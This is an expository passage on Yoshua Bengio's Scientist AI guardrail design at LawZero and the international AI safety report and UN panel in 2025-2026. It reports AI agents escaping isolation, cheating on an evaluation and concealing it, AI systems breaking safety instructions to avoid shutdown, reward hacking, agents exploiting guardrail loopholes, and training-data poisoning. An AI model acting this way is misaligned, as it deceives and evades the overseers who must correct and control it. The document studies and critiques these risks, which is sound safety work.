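The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine answers questions by weighing what those theories predict. The method is Bayesian, so each theory starts with a probability, called its prior, which is usually higher for simpler theories. The system then raises the probability of theories that predicted the data well and lowers that of the others. The updated probability is called the posterior. If several theories still fit, the system keeps them all, and its answers reflect their disagreement.

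Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, determined by a system's intelligence, its goals and its "affordances", the actions available to it. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but have no affordances. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the plan as limiting a system's affordances and goals while continuing to increase its intelligence.

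In July 2026 LawZero published a more mathematical version of the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Its central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true, given some information. It can answer at once, or it can use an Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to evaluate. For a mathematical conjecture, for instance, the Explainer might sketch a proof, and the Predictor would estimate whether each step holds. Ordinary software that people can inspect would handle any actions, such as searches.

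Two changes to training are meant to keep goals out of the Predictor. The first, "contextualisation", rewrites the training data to separate claims from facts. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) distinguishes "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true". In the paper's example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, and the Predictor would have to work out separately how likely the claim is to be true. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would enter the data as facts.

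Most human writing would therefore enter as claims, so the Predictor might never learn to answer factual questions about politics or history. To prevent this, the Explainer must always consider that somebody may have made a claim because it is true. If many unconnected witnesses report a flood, the simplest explanation is often that it happened. The researchers assume that factual explanations will usually be the simplest, but they acknowledge that experiments must test this.

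The other change is "consequence invariance", which means that training would never reward the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Chatbot developers do the opposite when they reward a model for pleasing a rater, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that this teaches models to "care" about the effects of what they write. The Predictor would be rewarded only for explaining a fixed set of data. Developers couldn't even choose between two versions based on which had performed better in use. They could include those results in the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

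According to the 2025 paper, Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power, whereas agents tend to become more dangerous. The training problem has one correct solution, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. Companies could then improve the product and its safety at the same time. But the correct solution is only the best conclusion from the data and the priors. If the data contained too little information about a new kind of weapon, more computing power would make the system's calculations more exact, but its conclusions about the weapon would still be poorly informed.

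### How the guardrail would work

As a guardrail, Scientist AI would check each action an agent proposed before it took effect. The Predictor would estimate the probability of the action causing a specified harm, and the surrounding software would block the action if that probability exceeded a threshold. People would set the threshold based on how much risk they were willing to accept.

The simplest estimate is an average over the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

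P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory, data)

The symbol Σ means that the system calculates the product for each theory and adds up the results. In an invented example, an agent wants to install a software patch on a hospital's computers. The theory that the patch is sound has a weight of 0.9 and gives a 0.001 probability of harm. The theory that the patch has a serious flaw has a weight of 0.1 and gives a 0.3 probability of harm. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0309. This is above the example's threshold of 0.01, so the guardrail blocks the patch.

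A guardrail that relied only on the most plausible theory would have estimated the risk at 0.001 and allowed the installation. Nearly all the estimated risk comes from the theory that is probably wrong. This is why Bengio wants a system that keeps considering several theories, even when one seems much more plausible than the rest.

The 2026 paper refines the test for cases where the system's own answer might do harm. The refined test compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it does not, and blocks the answer if answering raises the odds too much. Without this comparison, the system might refuse to answer questions during an epidemic just because harm was already likely.

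### A more cautious rule

The average can still be far too low. If the second theory in the hospital example is true, the probability of harm is 0.3, almost ten times the average. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare this to a committee of wise people in which one member has the correct theory, but nobody knows who. If that person is outvoted, the committee may approve something dangerous. The safest policy would be to follow whoever predicts the most harm, but then a single implausible theory could block everything. Bengio and his colleagues therefore proposed two rules that take plausibility into account.

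Under the first rule, the guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm it predicts, then selects the theory with the highest product. The risk estimate is that theory's unweighted probability of harm. For the hospital, the products are 0.0009 and 0.03, so the guardrail selects the second theory and estimates the risk at 0.3.

Under the second rule, the guardrail ranks the theories by plausibility and shortlists each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm on the shortlist. The flawed-patch theory has a weight of 0.1 and the combined weight is 1, so the theory is shortlisted if α is 0.04 but not if α is 0.2.

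| Rule | Estimated probability of harm | Threshold of 0.01 | Threshold of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.0309 | Blocks | Allows |
| Highest product | 0.3 | Blocks | Blocks |
| Shortlist, α = 0.04 | 0.3 | Blocks | Blocks |
| Shortlist, α = 0.2 | 0.001 | Allows | Allows |

Theorems show when these cautious estimates are at least as high as the true probability of harm. For both rules, the set of theories must be countable and include the true one, which must have a prior probability above zero. The theorem for the highest-product rule also requires distinct theories and independent observations drawn from a distribution that never changes. Its guarantee holds only after a sufficient but unspecified number of observations. An agent's observations usually wouldn't be independent, because its actions affect what it sees next.

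The shortlist rule works without independent observations. The user first chooses δ, the chance of failure they will accept. If α is less than δ multiplied by the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate never falls below the true risk for any action. For example, if the true theory had a prior of 0.5 and the user accepted a 10 per cent chance of failure, α would have to be below 0.05.

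Nobody knows the prior of the true theory, because nobody knows which theory is true. A researcher can make a safe guess in a game with a few possibilities, but a system that considered a vast number of theories about the whole world would give most of them tiny priors, so α would have to be tiny too. The shortlist might then include so many alarming theories that the guardrail blocked almost everything. Bengio and his co-authors listed excessive caution first among their six open problems.

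### What researchers have built and measured

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a game played on a machine with ten levers. Each lever had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden rule determined which features increased its payoff. A program chose levers for up to 25 turns and used the payoffs, which varied at random, to update its beliefs about which of 1,024 possible hidden rules was correct. If a payoff exceeded a limit, the machine exploded and the game ended. The program's goal was to get high payoffs, which conflicted with safety, much as a company's pursuit of profit might.

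The researchers ran 10,000 games with each guardrail at several thresholds. For comparison, they included a guardrail that was given the hidden rule. The averaging guardrail prevented every explosion at strict thresholds but often failed at looser ones. The shortlist guardrail blocked almost every action when α was close to zero, so the program rarely exploded but earned little reward. With α close to one, it blocked very few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes with lower rewards and more explosions.

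The rule with the stronger guarantee therefore had no clear practical advantage in this game. The test was also easy in important ways. There were few enough theories for a computer to check them all, the true theory was always among them, and nobody could dispute whether the machine had exploded. The experiment shows that the rules can work as intended in a small world, but it provides little evidence about whether they would work for an agent with internet access.

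Even the cheating guardrail often failed at a threshold of 0.1. According to the paper, if each of 25 actions has a 0.1 probability of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is about 93 per cent. The same calculation gives 22 per cent for a threshold of 0.01. An agent working for hours could take far more than 25 actions, so its guardrail would need a much stricter threshold for each action, or a way to judge a whole plan.

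LawZero's research also includes experiments on existing language models. In one, Fornasiere, Bengio and others disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed a chosen sentence, either by switching off some of its activations or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. After seeing examples, they could also learn to tell the two disturbances apart.

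Developers have switched off activations during training to make models more reliable, and sometimes add noise when people use them. A model that can distinguish the two might detect whether it is in training and behave better when it is. The researchers discuss this as a possibility and have not observed it. The experiment somewhat supports Bengio's worries about current models, but it doesn't test his alternative.

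Much of Scientist AI has not been built yet. The July 2026 paper lists requirements for contextualisation but does not provide a finished algorithm. It also specifies that the Predictor should not start from an existing language model, which would already have learned by imitation. LawZero would therefore have to train it from scratch on rewritten data, which is likely to be expensive. At LawZero's launch, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio planned to demonstrate the method with open-source models and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a full-size version. The 2026 paper still allows for such experiments as evidence that the approach is worth pursuing.

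In July 2026 Nvidia donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale.

### Greater optimism and a change of programme

Bengio became much more hopeful before most of this work was finished. In January 2026 he told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year. He was increasingly confident that researchers could solve the technical problem in "a reasonable number of years", perhaps before misaligned systems became powerful enough to do terrible damage. Goldman attributed the change to a line of thinking rather than a single breakthrough. Having a fairly detailed plan gave Bengio reason for optimism, but his confidence rested on an argument that he and his colleagues had developed themselves and had not yet tested on a large system.

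By autumn 2026, Bengio expected serious trouble sooner than before. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he attributed this to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model and the attack on Hugging Face, and explained that LawZero had changed its research programme to pursue shorter-term goals. LawZero wanted to show that a different kind of training would not "almost systematically lead to reward hacking", in which a system scores well on the measure of success without doing what people asked.

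Bengio compared current training to rewarding drivers for arriving quickly while using detectors to catch speeding. The drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there, and very clever ones might hack them. He would prefer drivers who believe that God is watching and that they can hide nothing. The analogy helps explain the problem, but his ideal driver is still a well-behaved agent trying to get somewhere, whereas a Predictor has no goal.

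The comparison fits a plan that Bengio described to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with a podcast. LawZero would first build an honest Predictor without reinforcement learning, then use similar mathematics to train an agent with its own guarantees. The 2025 paper had also proposed working on short-term and long-term solutions in parallel, so that something would be ready if powerful AI arrived early. The new programme therefore looks like a change of priorities rather than a retreat from Scientist AI.

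Bengio gave CBS no results from the new programme. If it produces any, companies may find them easier to use than a new kind of AI, because reward hacking already makes their agents unreliable. But a method that reduces cheating would support a weaker claim than the one LawZero began with. An agent that cheats less often still has goals, and developers would need to know what it does in situations they haven't tested.

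### Competition from agents

Critics may object that few companies will choose a system that only predicts over one that acts, since customers want agents to write software and answer emails. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that competition favours more autonomous systems. They hoped that a safer way to get many of AI's benefits would make it easier for countries to agree on limits.

They also argue that people can get much of the value without an agent. A Scientist AI could propose hypotheses and estimate which experiment would best distinguish between them, and scientists would decide whether to run it. For companies that insist on agents, LawZero offers the guardrail. This is a good answer to the objection that a system without goals would be useless. It is strongest in science and medicine, where a reliable estimate of uncertainty is valuable in itself.

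The case for Scientist AI is less convincing on cost. Bengio said at the launch that the guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. Somebody would therefore have to train a Predictor that kept up with the best agents and run it whenever an agent was about to do something important. The slower method, which averages over many explanations, would add delay and expense. The design alone gives a company in a race little reason to accept this, though it might if a law required it or if accidents were costing more than the guardrail would.

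### Defining harm

A guardrail can block harmful actions only if it has some criterion for harm. The 2025 paper points out that nobody seems able to write down the difference between right and wrong without listing every possible case. The same difficulty applies to writing instructions for a guardrail.

The 2024 paper argues that developers don't need a perfect definition of harm. They could describe harm in ordinary language, and the system would treat each reasonable interpretation as another theory to weigh. A cautious guardrail could then block an action that was harmful under any plausible interpretation. But the system would need data about harm, and the paper leaves the method for producing it to future work. It also lists turning ordinary language into usable probabilities as an open problem.

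This reply works reasonably well for disasters that almost everyone would recognise, such as an agent releasing a dangerous virus. It doesn't settle questions on which people disagree, such as whether a misleading but legal political advertisement is harmful. The 2026 design would record that various people had called the advertisement harmful, but there is no guarantee that it would converge on moral truth. Whoever chose the definition of harm and the threshold would still have to decide, and would have considerable power over what agents could do.

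An agent might also interfere with the evidence, for example by disabling an alarm before causing damage. Suppose one theory defines harm as the damage and another defines it as the alarm sounding. Both fit the data equally well until someone interferes with the alarm. The paper shows that the shortlist is very likely to keep both theories up to that point if α is small enough. The guardrail can then try to block the first attempt at tampering, provided the true theory counts tampering as harmful. It has to work the first time, because a successful attempt would produce data that favour the wrong theory.

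### Inference with limited computing power

Because nobody can calculate exact probabilities over every theory of the world, LawZero plans to train a neural network to estimate them. Most of the computation would be done in advance so that the network could answer quickly. To allow for the remaining error, the system would use wide safety margins and refuse to answer when uncertainty was high.

This is a sensible plan, since engineers in many fields use approximations successfully. However, the 2024 theorems assume exact posterior probabilities, and the 2026 paper's claims about accuracy apply as data and computing power grow without limit. LawZero has yet to publish experiments testing how close a network of realistic size would come. Refusing to answer also has a drawback, because a guardrail that blocks every unfamiliar action may be safe but would make an agent nearly useless for new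 problems.

Approximation errors are more dangerous when another system is looking for them. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues asked how developers could ensure that an agent had not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. If an agent earns rewards whenever the guardrail lets it finish a task, its training may favour dangerous actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates. The 2026 paper's guarantee does not cover deliberately misleading queries. This is a serious gap in the case for the guardrail, because LawZero wants to use it on agents that may be trying to get around it.

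*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any procedure that labels every agent either safe or unsafe will mislabel at least one. The proof constructs an agent that runs the procedure on itself and then does the opposite of what its label predicts, making a dangerous request if the label is "safe".

Despite this result, LawZero's guardrail could be useful. Scientist AI would judge proposed actions, give probabilities and sometimes refuse to answer, so it wouldn't need to permanently label every agent. It could block the dangerous request when the agent made it. But the proof is a good reason to distrust any promise that a guardrail will catch everything. *AI Safety* recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls, which seems wise even if the Predictor turns out to be very accurate.

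### Whether a predictor could become an agent

Long before LawZero existed, people worried about AI systems that only answer questions. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) pointed out that an AI confined to a perfectly secure computer can still affect the world through its answers, perhaps by persuading its controllers to release it. One of the paper's remedies was to let the system choose only from a limited set of answers that people had good reason to think safe.

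LawZero wants to allow a much wider range of answers, so it tries to prevent the system from developing a motive to manipulate people. With consequence invariance, training would not reward the Predictor for persuading anyone. The Predictor would also keep no memory from one question to the next, which would make it harder to carry out a long plan. These measures are a strong reply to the claim that every capable predictor must come to seek power, because a system can predict what a thief will do without gaining anything from the theft.

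A prediction can change what happens even if the predictor has no goals. For example, a forecast that a candidate will lose an election may come true because it discourages the candidate's supporters. The 2025 paper suggested asking Scientist AI what would happen in an imagined world where its forecast had no effect. Under the 2026 design, the Predictor can also estimate the effects of publishing a forecast. If any of several forecasts would come true if published, the surrounding software chooses among them by rules that people can inspect. This is better than leaving the choice to a neural network, but the choice still determines what happens.

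A more difficult objection is that training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, including one with hidden goals. The main theorem of the 2026 paper addresses this with an upper limit:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

All possible Predictors are grouped by how far they are from the honest posterior, and R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training. C is the most that training could multiply this share. In another invented example, if one Predictor in a million is dangerous and training could make such Predictors 100 times more common, the chance of getting one is at most 1 in 10,000.

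Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small. To help cause a complicated disaster without being stopped by the guardrail, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger consistently across many questions. Random errors would rarely produce that pattern, and training would not directly favour it, because training does not take the consequences of predictions into account.

The inequality follows from the assumptions, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. The paper gives reasons to think so, but no measurements from a trained Predictor. A neural network's errors are also often related, so a single error about how one type of computer virus spreads might lead it to underestimate the danger in thousands of similar cases. The theorem is not meant to cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, which could still harm people.

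Researchers also have no complete way to find out what a neural network has learned. LawZero's design requires the Explainer to put its reasoning into words, and training would penalise reasons that didn't support the conclusion. This should make some kinds of deception harder, but LawZero admits that the network could contain information it never expresses in language, where a hidden goal might survive. It argues that a dangerous goal would still have to produce a consistent pattern of false estimates, which brings the argument back to C and R. LawZero has given reasons to think hidden goals are less likely under this design, but it hasn't yet shown by how much.

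The theorem also cannot stop someone from deliberately turning an honest Predictor into an agent. As the 2025 paper explains, a user could simply ask the system which action would best achieve a goal, carry it out, report what happened and ask again. The system would have no goal of its own, but it would help pursue the user's, which might be to build a weapon. The paper proposes guardrails, tight security and legal controls to prevent this. A user who managed to steal a copy could remove the guardrails, so LawZero would have to protect Scientist AI more carefully as it became more capable.

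## 2025 to 2026: the Report loses American backing and a United Nations panel begins work

Donald Trump returned to the White House nine days before the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025. On his first day he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which Bengio had called an important first step. A year later his administration declined to back the Report's second edition. By then the United Nations General Assembly had created a scientific panel with a much wider remit, and Bengio soon became co-chair of that panel also, with the journalist Maria Ressa.

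### Paris and the renamed institutes

On 6 February 2025 Bengio presented the Report in Paris, where scientists were meeting ahead of the third AI summit. According to Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025), he warned that technology companies' race to build more powerful systems could have harmful effects. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just intensified that race with a low-cost model. The Report recommends no policies, but the article said it had pushed for tighter regulation. The confusion was understandable, since Bengio, the Report's chair, had spent two years asking for regulation in his own name.

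About sixty countries, including China and India, signed the summit's closing declaration. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety and that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text didn't adequately address national security or how global governance would work in practice. The declaration dealt mainly with access, jobs and sustainability, so neither the signatures nor Britain's refusal was good evidence of how much a government cared about AI safety.

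Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wanted it to concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not to work on bias or free speech. In June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and presented the change as a move away from regulation.

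Both institutes continued to test models. The American centre already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it announced that it would also evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). A month later, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access to their most advanced models. The order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gave only a consultative role to the standards institute that houses the centre.

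The British renaming had little direct effect on the Report. Its mandate still came from the Bletchley summit, and Britain still provided staff. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list nine members of the secretariat at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila. The Mila staff in Montreal give the project a second base, outside the British government, although Bengio founded Mila.

### Two updates and a narrower edition

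Bengio issued the first of the Report's two short "Key Updates", on new capabilities and their implications for risk, on 15 October 2025. The second, on safeguards, followed on 25 November. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) reported the second update's main findings. Developers had made their models better at resisting malicious users, but skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past the safeguards about half the time. An attacker could also compromise a model by inserting as few as 250 malicious documents into its training data.

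The number of companies with written plans for managing serious risks had more than doubled during 2025, but nobody knew how well the plans worked. Models that anyone can download were less than a year behind the leading ones. This weakens even effective plans, because a company can withdraw a dangerous model from its own servers but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in New Delhi. Bengio and his colleagues cut the sections on particular risks from thirteen to eight, keeping those on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, criminal content, unreliability, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy. Bengio explained in his foreword that analysis was especially valuable at the frontier, where uncertainty was greatest. Leaving wider concerns such as bias and privacy to the UN panel was sensible, but neither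 body will cover them if that panel closes.

The first edition had often reported that "some experts" held a view, with little explanation of what that view implied. To fix this, the writers also included more specific scenarios in the 2026 edition, drawing on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. In these scenarios, progress by 2030 could slow because data or energy ran short, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically if AI systems began to accelerate AI research.

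Evidence on several risks had grown. Some developers had released models with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Companies had found signs in their own security analyses that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI in cyberattacks. Testing before release had become less reliable because more models could distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, though most measures in the field remained voluntary.

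Bengio's team described the abilities of AI agents more carefully in the Report than in its publicity. The Report said agents could "reliably complete" some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. The launch announcement from the International AI Safety Report (2026) described tasks that would take a person "multiple hours". Both statements can be true, because an agent may occasionally finish a long task that it usually fails. But a minister who read only the announcement would have got a stronger impression of what agents could reliably do.

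### The American refusal

The United States had a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel for both earlier editions, but not for this one. Bengio confirmed in an interview that the American government had declined to back the new edition. He said American officials had commented on earlier drafts before declining. The Department of Commerce, which had supplied the previous nominee, did not respond to a request for an explanation.

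Bengio did not say whether the Americans objected to the content. A general retreat from international bodies is the more likely reason, since the United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement weeks earlier. It had also accepted a place on the Panel for the January 2025 edition, which covered more risks than this one, though that was under a different president. The government has given no official explanation, so nobody outside it can be sure.

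Losing American backing had little practical effect on the Report, because no government had a veto over it. Researchers at Harvard, Stanford, MIT and Princeton still helped to write it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts. China kept its nominee. The loss matters more for what governments do next, because most of the companies whose models the Report describes are American, and the US government is best placed to act on its findings.

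Bengio did not expect the New Delhi summit to produce a treaty. He told Transformer that countries could coordinate informally and that such meetings helped them do so. Speaking as a researcher rather than as chair, he predicted that countries would eventually want an agreement out of self-interest, as they had over nuclear weapons, because each would want its rivals to follow rules.

It is unclear whether there will be a third edition of the Report, or whether Bengio would chair it. In November 2025 he announced roughly when the second edition would appear, but his foreword to that edition does not mention a third. Britain's promise to keep providing a secretariat gives the project some security but does not include a date for another edition.

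### How the UN panel came about

In September 2024 the UN's member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on technology that included creating a scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325. The resolution gave the panel's scientists the job of establishing the facts and set up a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments would discuss policy.

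The UN invited applications for the panel, and Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 names to the Assembly. Tanner and colleagues report that the selection extended across 140 countries. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the whole list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. According to Euronews, Guterres said the panel would let all countries discuss AI "on an equal footing", whatever their technical capacity.

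The resolution required the panel's members to elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Bengio and Ressa, a Philippine journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize for defending press freedom. Ressa, who has spent years documenting how social media spreads lies, considered the gravest danger of AI already visible. Bengio's fame and his experience running a similar project must have helped his candidacy.

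The members serve in a personal capacity. They come from 37 countries, and no country has more than two, according to the list published by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The United States has two, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, although its government voted against the panel. China and Germany also have two each.

### How the two bodies differ

| | The Report | The UN panel |
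|---|---|---|
| Mandate | From the countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit; Britain provides a secretariat until they find a permanent home | From the General Assembly, for three years |
| Membership | More than 30 writers under Bengio; over 30 countries and organisations nominate advisers | 40 experts, whom the General Assembly appoints |
| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage them | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI, except in the military |
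| Speed | One edition a year, with two shorter updates in 2025 | One report a year, with briefs on urgent subjects |
| Final say on the text | Bengio | The members, by broad consensus |
| Freedom from governments | Governments' nominees comment but have no veto | Governments choose the members but do not approve the findings |

The UN panel answers two of the objections to the Report. Most of the Report's writers in January 2025 worked for American or British organisations, but the panel includes experts from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Uganda and Saint Kitts and Nevis. On the panel, Bengio cannot settle a disagreement by himself, so it matters less that one of the chairs is a campaigner.

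Requiring consensus limits what the UN panel can publish. At the launch of the panel's first report, Ressa explained that 40 people who have to agree "build toward the center" and that the published text was the minimum they all accepted. The Report's writers can describe a minority's fears at length and let readers judge them, while a claim that only a few UN panel members find convincing has to be negotiated with the rest before it can be included.

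Governments can also influence the panel through its membership. The General Assembly chose the members and will presumably choose their successors when their terms end, so a government that dislikes what the panel publishes could try to change who sits on it. Governments cannot edit the panel's findings, and under the UN's rules neither can the secretariat. Under the British arrangement, Bengio rather than any government picks the writers, but the project's weakness is that it relies heavily on one government for its staff.

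The two projects overlap more than the table shows. Besides Bengio, two UN panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany and Teresa Ludermir of Brazil, are senior advisers to the Report. Both bodies describe policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma". At a policy discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised, participants thought international bodies were converging on a common set of AI risks, partly because of these two reports. Because the reports share a chair, some experts and much of the literature, their agreement supports a finding less strongly than agreement between two unconnected reviews would.

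### The preliminary report of July 2026

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, five months after the General Assembly appointed it. In the United Nations transcript of the launch, Ressa told reporters that the members had written it in about a month and a half, with figures up to May. The United Nations (2026) called it a preliminary report and promised a comprehensive one in 2027.

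The members organised their findings under seven headings, from the progress of AI research to human rights and child safety. More than a billion people were using conversational AI every week, but use in poorer countries lagged far behind. The United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China had 15 per cent. Flattering chatbots had been linked to severe mental health crises, some fatal. AI had also helped radiologists detect breast cancer earlier and predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins.

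The panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking. Laboratory tests had shown AI systems breaking safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel, which included experts from Russia, China, the United States and 34 other countries, warned that the growing gap between AI's capabilities and people's ability to manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Someone could agree that control methods are inadequate without thinking disaster is likely, for example because they expect AI progress to stall soon.

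The panel left out military AI, which lies outside its mandate. Mila noted that the panel also declined to draw firm conclusions about AI's effects on the wider economy and the environment, because the evidence was too uneven. Bengio explained that good studies of AI's effect on jobs take a year or two, by which time AI has changed. Recent research had found some effect on young workers in some countries, but only a small effect on the labour market as a whole.

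Reporters at the launch repeatedly asked why the panel made no recommendations. An AFP journalist said that climate scientists had spent decades describing the problem through the IPCC and it hadn't worked, and asked whether the AI panel wouldn't fail in the same way. Bengio replied that facts and preferences are different and that mixing them distorts the facts. He gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example, and said that people who had seen it had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart.

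His answer explains why governments might trust the panel, but not why they would act on its findings. He and Ressa pointed to the Global Dialogue as the place for that. But the Dialogue has a weaker mandate than the panel. Tanner and colleagues report that the General Assembly has authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, while the panel has three years.

In practice, facts and recommendations were hard to keep separate. Ressa told reporters that the report was "very firm" that governments should regulate the systems that manipulate people rather than police individual pieces of content. Many readers will take that as policy advice. At the same event, Guterres, who is free to give advice, told governments not to wait.

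### Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with seats for all 193 UN member states. Bengio and Ressa presented their findings there. The European Union's representative came close to endorsing the panel's purpose, speaking of the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline. The United States, which had voted against the panel, sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who emphasised adoption and economic growth.

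The consultations before the meeting had drawn more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups put safety first, and only governments put building up their own AI capacity first. Bengio had seen the governments' priority at a General Assembly session on 19 June, where member states asked him and Ressa many questions about sovereignty and the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without it.

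At the policy discussion later in July, several participants saw the Geneva meeting as a modest success. They credited the panel's report with giving the UN an account of AI that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. Others had found the discussion abstract and saw no clear next steps. The participants were AI governance specialists whose opinions were reported anonymously, so their views do not show what ministers thought. But they suggest that the report's broad scope was useful for AI safety, because it presented the risk of losing control of AI to governments that had come to Geneva to talk about access to it.

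### The Hugging Face incident and the September brief

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around the restrictions meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep their test runs separate. Without a human directing the individual steps, they cheated on an evaluation, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's computer systems.

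The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had planned briefs on the environment, child safety and whether existing AI rules work, but its first brief, published on 21 September, was about this incident. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* drew on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR and wider research. The panel released it as an "advance unedited version" in time for the annual gathering of world leaders in New York. Bengio also addressed the Security Council that month.

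The panel mainly distinguished mistakes from misaligned goals. In a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the members explained that developers can often fix an ordinary mistake by making a system more competent. But if a system consistently works towards the wrong goal, greater competence makes the problem worse, because the system gets better at reaching that goal. The panel treated the incident as a case of a misaligned goal. Nobody had told the agents to cheat, and escaping onto the internet was a step towards cheating successfully.

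Bengio argued that three conditions for loss of control had come together outside a laboratory for the first time: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) offers two readings, the simpler being that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards had fallen behind capabilities. The more worrying reading is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Both readings can be true, but they call for different remedies. Better isolation would address the first problem, but an agent with the wrong goal would keep looking for a way around it.

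The panel concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. It also pointed out that failures could cross company and national borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. This is a good argument for sharing incident reports, whichever reading is correct.

The members declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but said this uncertainty was not evidence that AI systems would stay controllable. They did not recommend any measures. They reviewed possible defences, many of them from aviation and nuclear power, as options for governments to consider. Some coverage presented these as recommendations. Digital Trends' *UN panel warns that current AI safety measures cannot keep up* listed defences that the panel "wants", including activity logs and kill switches.

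The announcement's strongest claim, that the "traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", goes further than one incident can support. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills, and the brief itself found failures in isolation, handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and response. A better-run laboratory might have contained them. Still, the panel was right to treat the concealment as a separate problem, because poor isolation explains how the agents got out but not why they hid their cheating.

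The brief also shows that the panel can assess new events much faster than the Report usually does. OpenAI's part in the attack became public in July, and governments had an assessment by 40 experts two months later. The Report's next annual edition would have been at least four months away.

### Doubts about the panel's independence

A week after the preliminary report came out, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in the online publication Tech Policy Press that the report did not establish the panel's independence. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI companies it was assessing.

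Bengio's own laboratory, LawZero, has similar ties. Jaan Tallinn, who helps to fund it, was an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy, another of LawZero's first donors, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. These links do not show that anyone influenced the panel's findings, and the brief did little to protect the companies, since it used OpenAI's agents as its warning. But donors can also favour a particular view of AI's dangers, and many funders of AI safety research share Bengio's fears about loss of control.

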